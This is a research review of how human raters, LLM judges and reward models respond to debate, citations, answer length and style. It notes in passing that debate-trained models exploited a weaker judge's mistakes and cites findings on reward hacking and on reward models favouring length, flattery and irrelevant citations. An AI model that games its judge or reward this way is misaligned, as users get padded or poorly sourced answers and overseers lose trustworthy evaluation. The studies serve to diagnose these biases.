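Debate may help LLM judges less than it helps people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debates raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above guessing, while a single adviser didn't improve it. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% as a judge. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the other models barely changed. The experiment didn't test cited answers, but it suggests that debate can make a weak judge less accurate.

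Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a related method on sourced claims, with models in every role. An advocate quoted evidence for or against a claim, and a challenger quoted counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A program confirmed that the quotes were genuine. An auditor judged what each quote established, without knowing which side had offered it. Fixed rules then determined the verdict from the accepted quotes.

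A single model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of the 300 claims correctly. Asking it five times and taking the majority answer raised this to 196. Letting the advocate and challenger procedure overrule the single model gave 195, with a similar amount of computation. The procedure alone got only 153 to 164 right, because it reached no verdict on almost half of the claims. On these claims, opposing roles did no better than asking one model repeatedly. But every model received the same fixed set of passages, so the challenger couldn't search for evidence that the advocate had left out. The ability to do so is the main reason to expect debate to expose cherry-picking.

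A second search can help even without a debate. Huang and Deng (2026), in *CounterRefine*, had a model draft a short answer from web results and then search again with that answer in the query. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the model first answered Collin Roesler. The second search found a list of winners that named Annick Bricaud, and the model corrected its answer. On 4,326 factual questions, the extra step raised accuracy from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. In the Claude run, 180 changes helped and 8 hurt.

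These questions have one indisputable answer, so a single good page can settle them. Judging a disputed explanation requires weighing the evidence on both sides, and a search that includes the draft answer may find more pages that agree with it. In a smaller test on 300 other questions, a second search with only the original question did about as well, so the gain may come more from looking again than from the contrary evidence.

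All of these trials used debate or extra searches to check claims, whereas Menick, Nakano and their colleagues wanted debate to change what training rewards. Carro and colleagues cite early evidence on training through debate. In one 2026 experiment, models trained this way did less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task well) than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI judge's feedback. In another, debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

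## How citations affect which answer wins

Many readers won't make the effort to check a claim against its source, but links they never open can still impress them. WebGPT's votes are a poor guide to how often this happens, because OpenAI told its raters to penalise unsupported claims and citation errors. Voters in newer datasets were given far fewer instructions, or none.

### Users who vote on their own questions

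*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) analysed votes from a public website of the same name. Users enter a question and see answers from two anonymous search systems side by side, with clickable citations. They can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. The systems came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Users asked for a specific fact in only about a fifth of their questions. In the rest, they asked for things like analysis, recommendations and explanations.

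These users knew what they wanted to find out, whereas WebGPT's raters had to guess what a Reddit poster wanted to know. But people rarely ask questions they can already answer, so the users were probably less likely than experts to notice errors. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

To find out which properties of an answer go with winning, Miroyan and colleagues added them to the Bradley-Terry model. They followed the method of LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by the group behind Chatbot Arena, the larger voting site that hosts Search Arena. With one added feature, the formula becomes

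P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ × z)

Here s(A) and s(B) are the overall strengths of the two systems, z is the scaled difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and γ is that feature's coefficient. Because each system has its own strength, the γ for citations depends on whether systems do better than usual when they cite more than usual. A system that cites heavily and wins often isn't enough to make γ positive.

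The meaning of a coefficient depends on how z is scaled. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. Four citations against two give (4 − 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33, while twelve against ten give only 0.09. LMSYS then normalises these ratios so that the coefficients of different features are comparable. This usually means dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratios vary. If LMSYS did this, the citation coefficient of 0.209 means that an answer with a lead of one standard deviation in citations beats an otherwise equal answer 55.2% of the time, because sigmoid(0.209) = 0.552.

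| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a lead of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations of technology sites | 0.073 | 51.8% |
| Citations of Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48.2% |

Such a lead in citations is worth about 36 points on the Elo scale the site uses for its rankings. The best and worst systems were 178 points apart, so citations alone could not lift a weak system to the top. Perplexity's reasoning systems cited fewer sources than its systems without reasoning, yet scored slightly higher with users.

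Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A search that turns up plenty of good material may lead to both a better answer and more citations, and the regression would then attribute votes to the citations that were really due to the material. Longer answers also have room for more citations, but length can't explain the whole effect. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, had fitted length, citation count and types of source together in an early analysis of about 7,000 votes, and length and citation count both remained significant.

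Citation count had the largest effect when users asked for an analysis and no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. People who can test advice may care less about where it came from.

The negative coefficient for Wikipedia is small, and Arena's early analysis found no significant effect. After reading some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the coefficient is negative because Wikipedia's articles are often too broad for the question and can be out of date on current events. In one comparison about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet's sports section, which had more recent information. Users who vote this way may be judging sources sensibly.

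### Citations that don't support the claim

A preference for more citations would do little harm if the citations supported the claims they were attached to. To check whether they did, Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight types of question, downloaded the cited pages, and dropped conversations with pages they couldn't retrieve, which left 780. A version of Google's Gemini split each answer into claims, paired each with its citation, and labeled the cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked a subset of the labels. The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley-Terry model.

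Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and that the mere presence of citations may sway them.

The sample is too small to show that supporting and irrelevant citations count equally. With 780 votes and standardised features, each coefficient has a margin of error of at least 0.14. True values of 0.38 for supporting citations and 0.18 for irrelevant ones would also fit the data, and would mean that users valued support a good deal. The safer conclusion is that irrelevant citations didn't lose an answer votes and probably won it some.

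The "irrelevant" label also covers both serious and minor faults. Miroyan and colleagues found that some of these citations had only an invented connection to the claim, some led to pages on a related topic, and others accompanied an inference that went slightly beyond the page. Gemini had no label for partial support, so it could put a reasonable inference in the same category as an invented connection, even though a user who rewards the inference hasn't necessarily been fooled.

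Even so, a reward model that learned these coefficients from such votes would reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one. Finding a page on the right topic is easier than finding one that supports a particular claim, so training would encourage citations that are on topic but don't support the claim.

Miroyan and colleagues also compared systems with and without web search, but those tests don't isolate the effect of citations. A Gemini model without search lost to search systems by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. It may have lost because it had no citations or because it lacked current information. On the general-purpose site, where the researchers hid the citations to avoid biasing users, the same model did about equally well with search (143 votes) and without it (156), with 245 ties. But users ask different questions there. A cleaner experiment would show users the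 same answer with its own citations, with irrelevant ones or with none.

### How researchers vote

Researchers may be less swayed by a long list of references. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. The site began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training, and is now open to the public. By January 2026 it had collected 20,832 votes. The two models being compared receive the same passages from up to 30 papers or abstracts, and another model converts their answers to a standard plain-text format, so differences in search and formatting have much less influence than on Search Arena.

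Zhao and colleagues also tested whether raters would vote the same way again, which OpenAI did not do for WebGPT. Researchers who judged the same pair again after at least two weeks repeated their verdict 94% of the time, while two researchers with similar backgrounds agreed only 82% of the time. Some raters may have remembered their first vote, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement came from stable differences of opinion rather than guessing.

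Zhao and colleagues ran the same kind of regression as Miroyan and colleagues and found a coefficient of only 0.039 for citation count, compared with 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. Researchers therefore penalised bad citations about as strongly as they rewarded good ones, perhaps because they often recognise the cited papers and roughly know their findings. The comparison with Search Arena isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues used a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to label citations and combined irrelevant and contradicting ones in one category. Contradictions could account for part of the penalty.

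### Many sources or many citations

An answer with eight citations may draw on eight papers, or cite one paper eight times. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated these possibilities. They measured the diversity of an answer's sources with Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ p_i × log2(p_i)

where p_i is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Diversity rises when an answer uses more sources and when it spreads its citations more evenly among them. Four invented answers show how it differs from a simple count.

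| Answer | Citations | Sources | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4, cited once each | 2.00 |
| Q | 8 | 4, cited twice each | 2.00 |
| R | 8 | 8, cited once each | 3.00 |
| S | 8 | 4, one of them cited five times | 1.55 |

Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 SciArena pairs in which both answers had citations and one answer won. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets effects vary between groups, such as subjects or pairs of language models. They also accounted for each answer's length, the age of its sources and how much it said that the other answer didn't.

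Hou and colleagues did a similar analysis of 169 comparisons that *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected from 31 people with PhD-level expertise, about half of them in natural language processing. A language model drew the questions from survey articles, and two systems answered them using papers they retrieved. In this data, Hou and colleagues could also count mismatched citations, which are numbers in the text with no entry in the reference list, or entries with no number in the text.

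The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for a lead of one standard deviation.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Source diversity | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Citation count | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Unique content | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |

Hou and colleagues conclude that people prefer more diverse citations but fewer of them overall. But the regression estimates the effect of extra citations while holding diversity constant, which is like comparing P with Q. Researchers who prefer P may dislike seeing the same few papers cited repeatedly, without objecting to an answer that uses more papers. Going from P to R raises both count and diversity, which have opposite effects. If both rose by one standard deviation, the net effect would be a loss of about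 2 points in SciArena and a gain of about 5 in ResearchQA.

The ResearchQA figures are tentative. They come from only 169 pairs, so the margins of error are six to nine points, and the effect of citation count is barely significant. Every pair also compared an answer from GPT-4.1 mini with one from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression doesn't control for which model wrote which answer. If one model tended to write longer answers with more varied sources and also explained things better, the regression would attribute some votes to length and source diversity that were really due to the explanations. Similarly, if the model that made more mismatched citations was also worse in other ways, the regression would attribute some of its losses to those citations that had other causes. Controlling for the model would show how much this matters.

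Another possible reason for the large effect of length in ResearchQA is that Yifei and colleagues had their experts rate how fully each answer covered a checklist of points, as well as choose a winner. Longer answers tend to cover more points, so thinking about coverage may have led the experts to favour them.

In SciArena, Zhao and colleagues found a positive coefficient for length (0.141), but Hou and colleagues found no significant effect, probably because they accounted for unique content. If researchers prefer a longer answer because it contains information the other one doesn't, a regression that omits unique content will show this as an effect of length.

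### Why the findings on citation count differ

Search Arena's users seem to want more citations, while the researchers in Hou and colleagues' analysis seem to want fewer. A lead of one standard deviation in citations went with a gain of 5.2 points in Search Arena and about 1 point in Zhao and colleagues' analysis of SciArena, but with a loss of 3.5 points in Hou and colleagues' analysis. Roughly half of this drop appears between the first two analyses, which applied much the same method to votes from different sites. The rest appears between the last two, which applied different methods to votes from SciArena. These shares are approximate because Hou and colleagues scaled the differences between answers differently from the other two studies.

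The part of the disagreement due to method is easier to investigate because the votes are public. Anyone could refit Hou and colleagues' model to SciArena without the diversity variable and see whether the effect of citation count moves back towards zero. Leaving out unique content instead would show how much that control matters, since answers with more content usually have more citations. How citations are counted may also matter. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of cited sources. If they counted each source once, their result partly reflects diversity, and the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

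Running Hou and colleagues' analysis on Search Arena would be the most useful check. They write that only SciArena and ResearchQA met their requirements, but Search Arena also has pairs of cited answers with clear votes, even if few of its questions are scientific. If its users also favoured diversity and disliked repetition, the choice of method would explain most of the disagreement.

The other part is harder to explain because the two sites differ in many ways. Search Arena has members of the public asking about whatever interests them, and SciArena has researchers asking about research. No group voted on both sites, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the voters from that of the questions. Comparing only the scientific questions may not isolate the effect of the voters, because the people who ask them on Search Arena may be researchers too. Still, the type of question alone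 seems unlikely to explain why researchers cared less about citation count, since scientific questions mostly call for explanation and analysis, and count mattered most for analysis on Search Arena.

Differences in how the answers are researched could also explain some of the gap. On Search Arena, each system does its own searching, so a longer list of sources can be a sign of more thorough research. On SciArena, both models work from the same passages, so extra citations don't reflect a wider search. Citation format may matter too. SciArena's citations are names and years in the text, and four in a row can make a sentence tiresome to read, while Search Arena's are compact links. But answers with more citations also tended to lose on ResearchQA, where most answers use bracketed numbers.

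Another possibility is that people want some citations but not too many. Both methods assume that each step up in citations has the same effect, on the scale they use. If the first few citations reassure readers and later ones get in the way, the estimated effect would depend on how many citations the answers in a dataset usually have. Hou and colleagues also excluded every pair in which an answer had no citations, which removes the cases where a first citation might help most. Researchers could test this possibility by estimating separate effects for low and high citation counts.

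### What LLM judges make of citations

LLM judges don't reliably predict how researchers vote. Zhao and colleagues tested models on 2,000 SciArena votes, and the best, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time. To find out why, Hou and colleagues had four openly available models judge the same pairs of answers as the researchers, showing them each pair in both orders. One was Skywork-Critic, the specially trained judge that ranked first in RAG-RewardBench. The researchers could look up the cited papers, but the models saw only the question and the two answers.

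The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a one-standard-deviation lead in SciArena.

| Judge | Source diversity | Citation count | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* | +9.2 |

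\* Not statistically significant.

Comparing effects within a row is more informative than comparing them between rows. Human votes vary for many reasons that the regression doesn't capture, and this variation shrinks every effect measured from them, so the models' larger figures don't necessarily mean stronger preferences. For the researchers, citation count mattered almost as much as unique content. For Llama, Gemma and Qwen it mattered far less than content or length, while for Skywork it mattered more than anything else in the table.

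Three of the four models favoured longer answers, even after the regression accounted for content. Telling the models to ignore length left 97% to 99% of their verdicts unchanged. Skywork, the fourth model, showed no preference for length, perhaps because it was trained as a judge. But it has a strong bias against citations, so a developer who chose it to avoid a length bias would get that bias instead.

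In ResearchQA, none of the four models significantly penalised mismatched citations, although the human experts apparently did. The models didn't need access to the papers to detect a mismatch, because it is visible in the answer.

Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than the regressions. They randomly picked one answer from each ResearchQA pair, altered its reference list without changing the text, and measured how much less often the judges chose that answer.

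In one version, they replaced each publication year with a year in the future, and in another with a wrong year in the past. In a third, they shuffled the words of each title. Each of these changes made all four judges less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. In the last version, they swapped the web addresses among the references, so that the links no longer matched the titles. This reduced the judges' preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for two of the four judges.

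A reader would probably rank these faults differently. Someone who wants to check a claim can still find a paper if its year is wrong, but swapped links lead to the wrong papers. The judges could not open the links, so they could have noticed the swap only from the addresses or from what they remembered about the papers.

Wrong past years also hurt an answer more than future years did, by 2.7 to 9.2 points across all the judges, even though a future date is obviously impossible. Past years may have made the sources look outdated, or the judges may have remembered when some of the papers came out. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that the judges notice references, but not that they can tell valid ones from invalid ones.

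Hou and colleagues recommend letting LLM judges open the cited pages. They also suggest giving both human and LLM judges explicit criteria for citations, as OpenAI had done for WebGPT's raters.

### Which claims people want cited

Citation count and diversity don't measure where the citations appear. A reader may want a source for a drug's side effects but not for common knowledge, which WebGPT's raters could accept without a citation.

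In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) studied which claims people most want cited. They collected Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged for problems such as vague wording, bias, jargon or a medical claim without a source. They showed 402 people pairs of sentences with different kinds of problem and asked which one should get a citation. After they removed broken sentences, 2,596 pairs remained.

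Medical claims beat every other category, winning 57% of the time against jargon and 76% against vague statements. The other preferences were mostly weak. People chose sentences that contained numbers 61.9% of the time, but those that named a person only 51.7% of the time, even though Ando and Harada say people typically demand citations for names.

Eleven language models judged the same pairs. The best, from DeepSeek, agreed with the human choice 62.7% of the time, and the smallest did no better than chance. All chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came within a percentage point. Nearly all were more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "Citation needed". People chose these 58.7% of the time, while one version of Llama chose them 74.8% of the time.

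Ando and Harada suggest that the models learned this habit from Wikipedia, where the "citation needed" tag is very common. That may be right, but the editors presumably had reasons for tagging those sentences, so a model that picks them may be good at identifying which claims need a source. Its choices may just be closer to those of experienced editors than to those of the people in the study.

It is also unclear how much better the models could have done, because only one person judged each pair and the data don't show how often two people would agree. If people agree only about 65% of the time on which of two unrelated sentences needs a citation more, a model that scores 62.7% is close to the limit.

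Ando and Harada then used direct preference optimisation to train five of the models on about 1,200 of the pairs. Agreement with people rose by a relative 9% to 12% in three models and fell slightly in the other two. The smallest model, which had started at chance, gained the most in relative terms. These models learned to choose between isolated sentences, and Ando and Harada leave to future work whether better-placed citations would help someone reading a full answer.

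## How length and style affect which answer wins

Longer answers won more often on Search Arena, and length had the largest effect of any feature in the ResearchQA analysis. Training on this preference could make models more informative or just wordier. To find out which, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained a model on WebGPT's votes and measured how much of its improvement came from writing longer answers.

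### Longer answers from the WebGPT votes

Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B, a small open model. They trained a reward model on the 19,600 released comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores of Llama-7B's answers. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

To isolate the effect of length, researchers sorted the answers by length into groups spanning 20 tokens each and compared average scores before and after training within each group. Scores rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on a set of conversations with machine-generated preferences, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes decided the winner.

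The 2% figure is based on few answers, because hardly any were as short after training as before. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the answers stayed much shorter and the share rose to 15%, which is still small.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a rule that looked only at length. The reward was highest for an answer of 156 tokens and fell as the length moved away from that target. The resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, while the model trained on votes beat it 58% of the time. LLM judges made these comparisons on 500 questions. A two-point difference in a sample that size could easily be chance, and the judges may have had their own bias towards length.

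Bias in the judges can't explain everything. The length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from the model trained on votes, and did nearly as well. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but they won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by describing more. If so, a reward for length can make answers more informative. The result is less favorable to the reward model, which more than doubled the length of the answers but gained almost nothing over rewarding length alone.

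### Why the scores followed length

The longer answer won 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons. A reward model based only on length would match that rate by scoring the longer answer just 0.23 points higher. OpenAI's instructions could easily have produced a preference of that size, since they ranked additional helpful information third among the criteria and irrelevant information last.

The reward model favored longer answers much more strongly than the raters did. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72. If both are roughly normally distributed, a model with that correlation gives the longer of two answers the higher score about 76% of the time. Noise in the raters' votes explains little of the difference between them and the model. If each rater picked the worse answer 16% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, the better answer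 would be the longer one in only 58% of pairs.

To find out why the reward model relied on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how much higher it scored the winning answer than the losing one in each pair during training. For most pairs, the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When it strongly favoured one answer, it usually chose the longer one, and it did so in most of its confident mistakes too. The model may have learned to rely on length everywhere from a minority of easy pairs in which the longer answer won.

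They tried several remedies. The table shows how answers to the WebGPT questions changed, with LLM judges again choosing the winners.

| Training | Average length in tokens | Wins against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100 | 42% |
| Ordinary | 230 | 50% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 | 49% |
| Long answers left out of training | 127 | 48% |
| Stronger penalty for drift | 120 | 45% |
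| Extra pairs with an off-topic loser | 139 | 49% |
| Only pairs with uncertain predictions | 141 | 44% |

Three of the remedies cut answer length by roughly 40% to 45% with no significant loss. One of them added pairs in which an answer to the question beat a good answer to a different question. It halved the correlation between length and score and slightly improved the reward model's accuracy, even though it didn't target length.

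The more obvious remedies did worse, and no remedy worked on all three datasets. Subtracting a penalty for length made training fail. Removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often eliminated the correlation, but the reward model was then right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On Stack Exchange, however, the same balancing shortened answers from 257 tokens to 148, and they beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time.

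These results come from a small model from 2023, and later reward models don't all share its bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded wordiness, while some of the best recent ones overcorrected and penalised it. Hou and colleagues' LLM judges also differed, with three of the four favouring longer answers.

Attempts to remove length bias can overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of removing it more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer. It also argues that correcting one bias can lead training to reinforce another. For instance, if length and bulleted lists both tend to accompany good answers, a reward model that can no longer use length may rely more on lists.

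### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges respond to style when the content stays much the same. It studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

*RATE* (2024) estimates how a feature such as length affects reward by comparing two rewrites of the same answer. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. A model that rewrites a text for length may also tidy its grammar or change its tone, and a comparison with the original answer would count those changes as effects of length. Many of these side effects should cancel out when both versions are rewrites. In a test that included ELI5 answers,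 *RATE* found that the second rewrite changed the estimated effect of length on reward.

Three people judged each pair. Paid online raters handled every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because those questions were technical. Four reward models trained on one popular preference dataset scored the same pairs. On average, their choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

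| Altered version | Chosen by reward models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The models and the human majority agreed much more about lists. The reward models chose the version with more structure 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while the study's three LLM judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

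The 39.4% figure somewhat overstates the models' errors, because the human majority was unreliable. The published agreement rate for length implies that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs that had a majority, no more than chance would produce. A perfect judge would often have disagreed with such a majority. The overall preference rates are better evidence, since random errors in single votes affect an average less. People chose the longer version in about a third of pairs, while the reward models chose it in well over half.

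In the preference data used to train the models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer in a pair used it, perhaps because people who know a subject use its terms. A reward model that learned to score the terms themselves highly would also reward jargon that a rewrite added for no reason.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models by training them further on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points.

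| Feature | Altered version chosen | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4* |
| Lists | −10.0* | +4.7* |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9* | +3.8* |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark for reward models barely changed. The fix clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. It also made the models choose longer versions less often, but there is no good evidence that their individual choices about length became closer to people's.

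The design of the new pairs may be partly responsible. The altered answer always loses, so the pairs train a reward model to penalize the feature even when people like it, as they do with lists. Moya and colleagues propose pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted property, where either answer can win. These would train the model to ignore that property.

### Finding criteria without a list

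A test of five features can't reveal a sixth. Two methods start from the votes and let software suggest what might have decided them.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with the answers alone. They use a standard model to convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference with a few features from a fixed set. They allow 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.

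At this stage a feature has numerical values but no description. To find out what it measures, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs with high values and ask what distinguishes the answers. GPT-5 might reply "uses emojis". A second model then applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the second model's labels don't match the feature's values.

Only then do they use the votes. For each remaining feature they fit

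P(A wins) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × length)

where "feature" and "length" are the differences between the two answers, and α allows for any general tendency to choose A. If β is positive, the feature goes with winning even among pairs with the same difference in length.

The order of the steps is useful because the first two show, before anyone votes, what a dataset could reveal. For example, if both answers in every pair cite sources equally well, collecting more votes won't show how much people value citations.

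Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, though not to WebGPT's. In all seven, answers were more likely to win if they addressed the question directly or if they used structured formatting instead of paragraphs. Other preferences depended on where the votes came from. The table gives changes in win rate in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Feature of the answer | Voters | Change |
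|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | Chatbot Arena users | +19 |
| Uncertainty or deflection in place of an answer | Raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset | −14 |
| A definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit users | +8 |
| Definitive opinions in place of neutrality | PRISM participants | −8 |

A developer who combined these datasets would reward confidence in some pairs and penalise it in others. The HH-RLHF result is especially worrying for informative answers. Raters may sensibly have marked down evasive replies to easy questions, but a reward model trained on their votes could learn to penalise honest doubt too.

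In Community Alignment, a dataset in which one model writes several deliberately different answers, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that the mentions were off topic. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting and thrift shops. Raters probably weren't hostile to the subject, since most described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these votes might give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability, even when they are about recycling.

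Individual raters in Community Alignment also had different tastes, and they differed most on whether they preferred lists or paragraphs. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs, but a model trained with a single reward model would give those people lists too.

The features predict votes fairly well, achieving about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. When Community Alignment's raters explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. But the method is poor at detecting accuracy, because embeddings seldom reflect whether a claim is true. Partly for this reason, the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers. Even if raters rewarded accuracy on the remaining questions, the results would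 probably not show it.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) work backward from votes to rules. They show a language model a pair of answers with its vote and ask for rules that would explain the choice. They then group similar rules, keep one from each group, and test how well each predicts the other votes. The rules that predict best form a short "constitution" that a person can read and edit.

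In one application they picked out rules that looked like biases and tested them on about 13,000 votes. Choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes and 57.7% of those in PRISM. The language model applying this rule was probably just picking the longer answer, and "overly" was its own addition, so the result may not mean that people like bloated answers. The model found the rule relevant to 97% of the pairs in both datasets, but half of PRISM's responses had 57 words or fewer, so the pairs can't nearly all have included an overlong answer. A rule that favoured general and vague answers was right only about 26% of the time, so people clearly preferred specific ones.

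Movva and colleagues compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI* on five datasets, using each method's ten leading features per dataset. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Their features were also more specific. Both methods find only correlations, so neither can show that a rater had a given reason in mind.

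### When length is a sign of quality

A better answer often needs to be longer, though the case for treating length as a bias assumes it needn't be. Explaining three causes of traffic usually takes more words than explaining one, and someone who asked what causes traffic has good reason to prefer the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate aim for this reason.

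Chen and colleagues searched the written feedback in PRISM and detected requests for longer or more detailed responses from 24% of participants, and for shorter ones from 7%. However, their search missed most requests of both kinds, and the responses were short to begin with. Length also mattered more when the user's message was longer and when the topic was controversial, and in both cases there is probably more to say.

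Participants also rated longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. That fits either explanation, since a longer response may contain more facts or may only seem to.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into how desirable the answer is and how much information it carries, and finds that length affects LLM judges' choices mainly through the amount of information. Hou and colleagues' result for researchers is consistent with this, because length no longer had a significant effect once the analysis accounted for content that the other answer lacked.

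In WebGPT's natural pairs, where extra words often brought extra content, people slightly preferred the longer answer. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, where the extra words were meant to add no content, people chose the shorter version about two-thirds of the time. The comparison is loose because the raters and questions differed, but it suggests that people mostly reward content and that some reward models have learned to reward length instead.

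### What an altered answer can show

Suppose one answer explains in 60 words why onions make people cry, and another gives the same explanation plus a tip about chilling the onion, in 120 words. If raters choose the second, either the tip or the length could be the reason. Adding a 60-word answer with the tip and a 120-word answer without it to the comparison would separate the two effects.

| | 60 words | 120 words |
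|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | Original short answer | Padded answer |
| Explanation and tip | Condensed answer | Original long answer |

Raters are rewarding length if they prefer the padded answer to the original short one, and rewarding the tip if they prefer the condensed answer to the original.

A regression on ordinary votes mostly compares the two original answers, so if one includes a useful tip that nobody has recorded, the regression attributes the tip's effect to length. Arena acknowledges this limit in its rankings, which adjust for length and formatting. For example, a worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better. Measuring content helps, but Hou and colleagues' measure counts anything the other answer lacks, including a digression.

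Regression is still useful for ranking systems. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression to an LLM judge's choices, then uses it to predict what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so the improvement suggests that the LLM judge had favoured them even more than people do.

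Matching answers by length tests whether one system beats another for reasons other than length. Singhal and colleagues did this by grouping answers into 20-token length ranges. But matching can't show whether people value length itself, and it discards most of the data when one system nearly always writes more. The few short answers from a wordy system may also be unusual, perhaps because they address easier questions.

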